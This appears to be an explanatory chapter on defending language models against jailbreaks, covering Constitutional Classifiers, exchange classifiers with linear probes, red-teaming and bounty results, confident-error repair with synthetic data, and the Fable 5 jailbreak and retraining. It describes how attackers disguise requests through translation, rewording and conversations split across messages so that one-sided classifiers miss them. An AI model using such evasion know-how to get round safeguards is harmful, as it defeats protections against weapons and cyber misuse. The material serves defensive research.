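Text has no natural perturbation budget, meaning a limit on how much an attacker may change an input. An attacker can change a pixel's color by a measured amount, such as 3%, but can't do the same to a word. Counting the changed words doesn't measure the change in meaning either, since inserting "not" may reverse a sentence's meaning, while translating the sentence changes every word but preserves its meaning. An attacker may therefore use any rewording that still asks for the same thing. A 20-word question with five acceptable choices for each word has about 95 trillion versions, even before the attacker translates it or spreads it over several messages.

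Without a perturbation budget, researchers can't report a standard robust accuracy. Instead, they run a fixed collection of jailbreaks, or pay people to attack the system (red-teaming) and count their successful attacks and the hours they spent.

Unlike attackers of image classifiers, attackers here need the guarded model to interpret the disguised request and still give a useful answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much two jailbreaks reduced accuracy on difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4, a language model made by Anthropic, answered 74.2% correctly without a jailbreak, 32.3% with one of them and 49% with the other. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

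Defenders also have an advantage with text, because they can target a gap by instructing a language model, for example to write questions about household chemicals in Polish, whereas targeting a gap with an image generator takes an extra loss term or a selection rule. The instruction also supplies the label, so no classifier with the same gaps has to guess it. The language model has learned from a vast collection of outside text, while the CIFAR-10 generators had only the classifier's own 50,000 training images. However, designers can only ask for examples of gaps that they or the model have thought of.

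### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe Anthropic's version of this method. It has five steps:

1. Write a "constitution", a list of forbidden and allowed kinds of content. For chemical weapons, obtaining restricted chemicals is forbidden and explaining school chemistry is allowed.
2. Have a language model with no training in refusal write questions under each heading, along with harmful and harmless answers.
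3. Vary these texts by translating them, rewording them and putting them into the style of known jailbreaks.
4. Have a language model invent further attacks from descriptions of known techniques.
5. Train one classifier on the questions and another on the answers, with a pool of ordinary harmless text added.

The second classifier updates its score after every token (a word or piece of a word) and cuts the answer off if the score passes a threshold.

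The best-known results come from two different versions of the system. The first was a prototype that 183 active participants attacked for an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The best participant got six questions answered in full detail across all of their reports. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical.

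The second version used a smaller model, more training data and a longer list of allowed content. In an automated test with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, it raised the share blocked from 14% to over 95%. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It made errors more often on chemistry, wrongly flagging 26% of a set of very difficult questions.

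The 95% is good evidence of coverage, because thousands of the prompts used disguises that were absent from the training data. It is weaker evidence about worst-case attacks, for two reasons. Sharma and colleagues wrote the prompts in advance, so nobody adapted them to the finished classifiers. They also used their jailbreak collection to choose the blocking thresholds.

A public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025 was a harder test. According to Anthropic's 2025 post *Constitutional Classifiers*, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days. Four participants then got answers to all eight, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline universal one.

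The challenge was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week when it could have fixed weaknesses as they appeared. Still, a single jailbreak worked on every question, even though one success in 300,000 chats would hardly affect an average block rate.

### A successor that reads both sides

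Cunningham and colleagues found that most of the first system's weaknesses came from disguised requests or answers that looked harmless to a classifier reading only one side of the conversation. They replaced the separate question and answer classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads both together. They didn't train it on a new kind of data, because the existing question classifier already did this job well. The improvement therefore came from giving the classifier more context, and more generated samples might not have achieved it.

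Reading everything twice is expensive, so the final system starts with a linear probe. The probe takes the internal activations that the guarded model computes anyway, multiplies them by learned weights and adds up the results, which costs almost nothing. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 · probe + 0.45 · classifier.

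Training the probe raises a labelling problem. Each generated exchange has one label, but a harmful exchange usually begins harmlessly, and ordinary training would teach the probe to suspect the harmless beginning. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each token t by

w_t = e^(z_t) / Σ e^(z_s),

where z_t is the probe's score, averaged over 16 tokens, and the sum runs over all positions s. If the scores at three positions are −3, −3 and 2, the last position gets about 99% of the weight. The probe can then treat the opening as harmless without a penalty.

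Paid red-teamers attacked four systems. In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that got more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | Serious jailbreaks | Attack queries | Compute (first generation = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
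| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The compute saving is clear, but the robustness gain is less certain. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up about four serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The systems also guarded different models.

Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of searching. The programme had found none for the two-classifier system either, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that outside experts did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The failure to find one for the final system may therefore reflect the limits of the search as much as the strength of the defence.

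The probe results also suggest that a second kind of information can cover errors that more examples of the same kind don't fix. The probe learned from the same generated exchanges as the separate classifiers, but on real jailbreak attempts the separate classifiers' scores agreed more with each other than with the probe's. Combining the probe with a separate classifier blocked more attacks than combining two separate classifiers. Training the probe on more than about a quarter of the data didn't improve it.

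### Describing a small model's confident errors

Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024), in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, start from a classifier's mistakes instead of a list of rules. They used two language models as classifiers, BERT (110 million parameters) and Llama 2 (7 billion), on three tasks:

- deciding whether a film review is positive or negative
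- deciding whether two sentences mean the same
- natural language inference, here deciding whether a sentence answers a question

The researchers attacked each classifier with two programs, one that swaps words for similar ones and one that introduces small misspellings. They then collected the confident errors, meaning wrong answers given with at least 65% confidence. In one negative review, for example, the word-swapping program replaced "haphazard" with "thoughtless".

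For each error, a person or GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, suggested a possible cause, then a different one that might lead to other errors. People wrote and labelled new examples to match the human suggestions, and GPT-3.5 did the same for its own. These examples added 2% to the training set. For comparison, the team instead added the same number of attacked texts with their correct labels. They then attacked the retrained classifiers on separate test texts.

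The table adds up the confident errors over all tasks, classifiers and attacks, and averages the accuracy under attack:

| Examples added | Confident errors | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14,099 | 12.6% |
| Attacked texts, relabelled | 12,718 | 13.2% |
| New texts by people | 11,928 | 14.2% |
| New texts by GPT-3.5 | 10,941 | 15.2% |

Lippmann and colleagues report that confident errors fell by an average of 19%, with a 22% fall using GPT-3.5's texts and a 16% fall using people's. People did better than GPT-3.5 on sentence equivalence but worse on the inference task, which several of them had misunderstood. The human-written texts cost $1,072, compared with $46 for GPT-3.5's. Accuracy on unaltered texts hardly changed.

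The repair corrected errors nobody had seen, since the test texts were new and the new examples helped more than the relabelled ones. But the attack programs were the same as before. The team also didn't test the second set of suggestions separately, so it's unclear whether those suggestions found new blind spots or the method only filled in the known ones.

When an attack swapped words in film reviews, training on GPT-3.5's examples cut BERT's confident errors by a third, from 1,882 to 1,241, but raised its accuracy only from 10.2% to 10.4%. BERT still misclassified nearly nine in ten attacked reviews. Its lower confidence in those errors is useful if a person checks uncertain cases, but the training didn't make it robust to worst-case attacks.

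A preliminary experiment with deliberate gaps in the training data had a similar result. The researchers trained a small network on film reviews after removing those that contained certain positive or negative words. They then described the gap themselves and had ChatGPT write reviews to fill it. Confident errors fell by 74% to 81%, compared with 31% when the removed reviews had been chosen at random and 55% when none had been removed. The attack's success rate changed by less than two percentage points. Filling a known gap works well, as it did with Defuse's image clusters, at least when someone can describe the gap exactly.

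### Breadth or attacks?

For image classifiers, adding generated samples without attacking them left robust accuracy near zero, and the gains came from attacking each sample during training. No published experiment on text separates the effect of adding samples from the effect of attacking them as clearly.

Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers generally caught more jailbreaks, at a fixed rate of false alarms, when trained on more data and more kinds of variation. Adding generated examples of *allowed* content raised robustness by more than 40%. These examples help because a classifier that can't tell school chemistry from weapons chemistry needs a high blocking threshold to avoid false alarms, and a high threshold lets more attacks through.

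The evidence on attacks is mixed. Automatically generated attacks improved the prototype, but Sharma and colleagues left them out of the second version. The supposedly harmless examples generated with them were too similar to forbidden content, which made the labels noisy. Generated images near a decision boundary also have noisy labels. But the second version still trained on texts in the style of known jailbreaks, so its 95% block rate doesn't show what breadth alone can achieve.

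The text attacks in Constitutional Classifiers come from descriptions of techniques that worked before. They are closer to augmentation than to PGD in adversarial training, because they don't target the current classifier. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues also trained a language model directly on successful attacks to stop it from giving harmful answers, but found that what it learned didn't generalize reliably, for instance from ordinary text to code.

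### Retraining after release

The closest equivalent to PGD's search is a slow cycle in which people find a jailbreak and the company retrains the classifier. Anthropic went through this cycle after releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken the safeguards shortly after the launch and that Anthropic rejected the claim. Researchers at Amazon then got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Their report led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

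According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a retrained classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless coding requests. The company argues that the breach was minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. By the company's own account, government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure covers only one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle new ones.

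Anthropic also relies on what it calls a safety margin. It trains its cybersecurity classifiers to separate four categories of use, from clearly dangerous to clearly benign, and sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless. If a guard's boundary is unreliable in some region, the guard can be set to block every request there, whereas a classifier that sorts frogs from trucks has no equivalent option. This blocks some legitimate users' requests too, but Fable 5 reduces the disruption by passing blocked requests to a less capable model.

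Retraining on generated data can later let a classifier allow some of the harmless requests it used to block. Fable 5 initially blocked almost all biology questions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the rules to spell out harmless uses, developed new training data from the new rules and retrained the classifier. Blocked biology requests fell by about 85%. The company says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but gives no figures for its resistance to jailbreaks.

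Real conversations can reveal gaps that nobody wrote a rule for. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude judge each conversation immediately after replying. At a 1% false-positive rate, Claude flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Since June 2026, Anthropic has used these judgements to find large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed and to improve its other classifiers.
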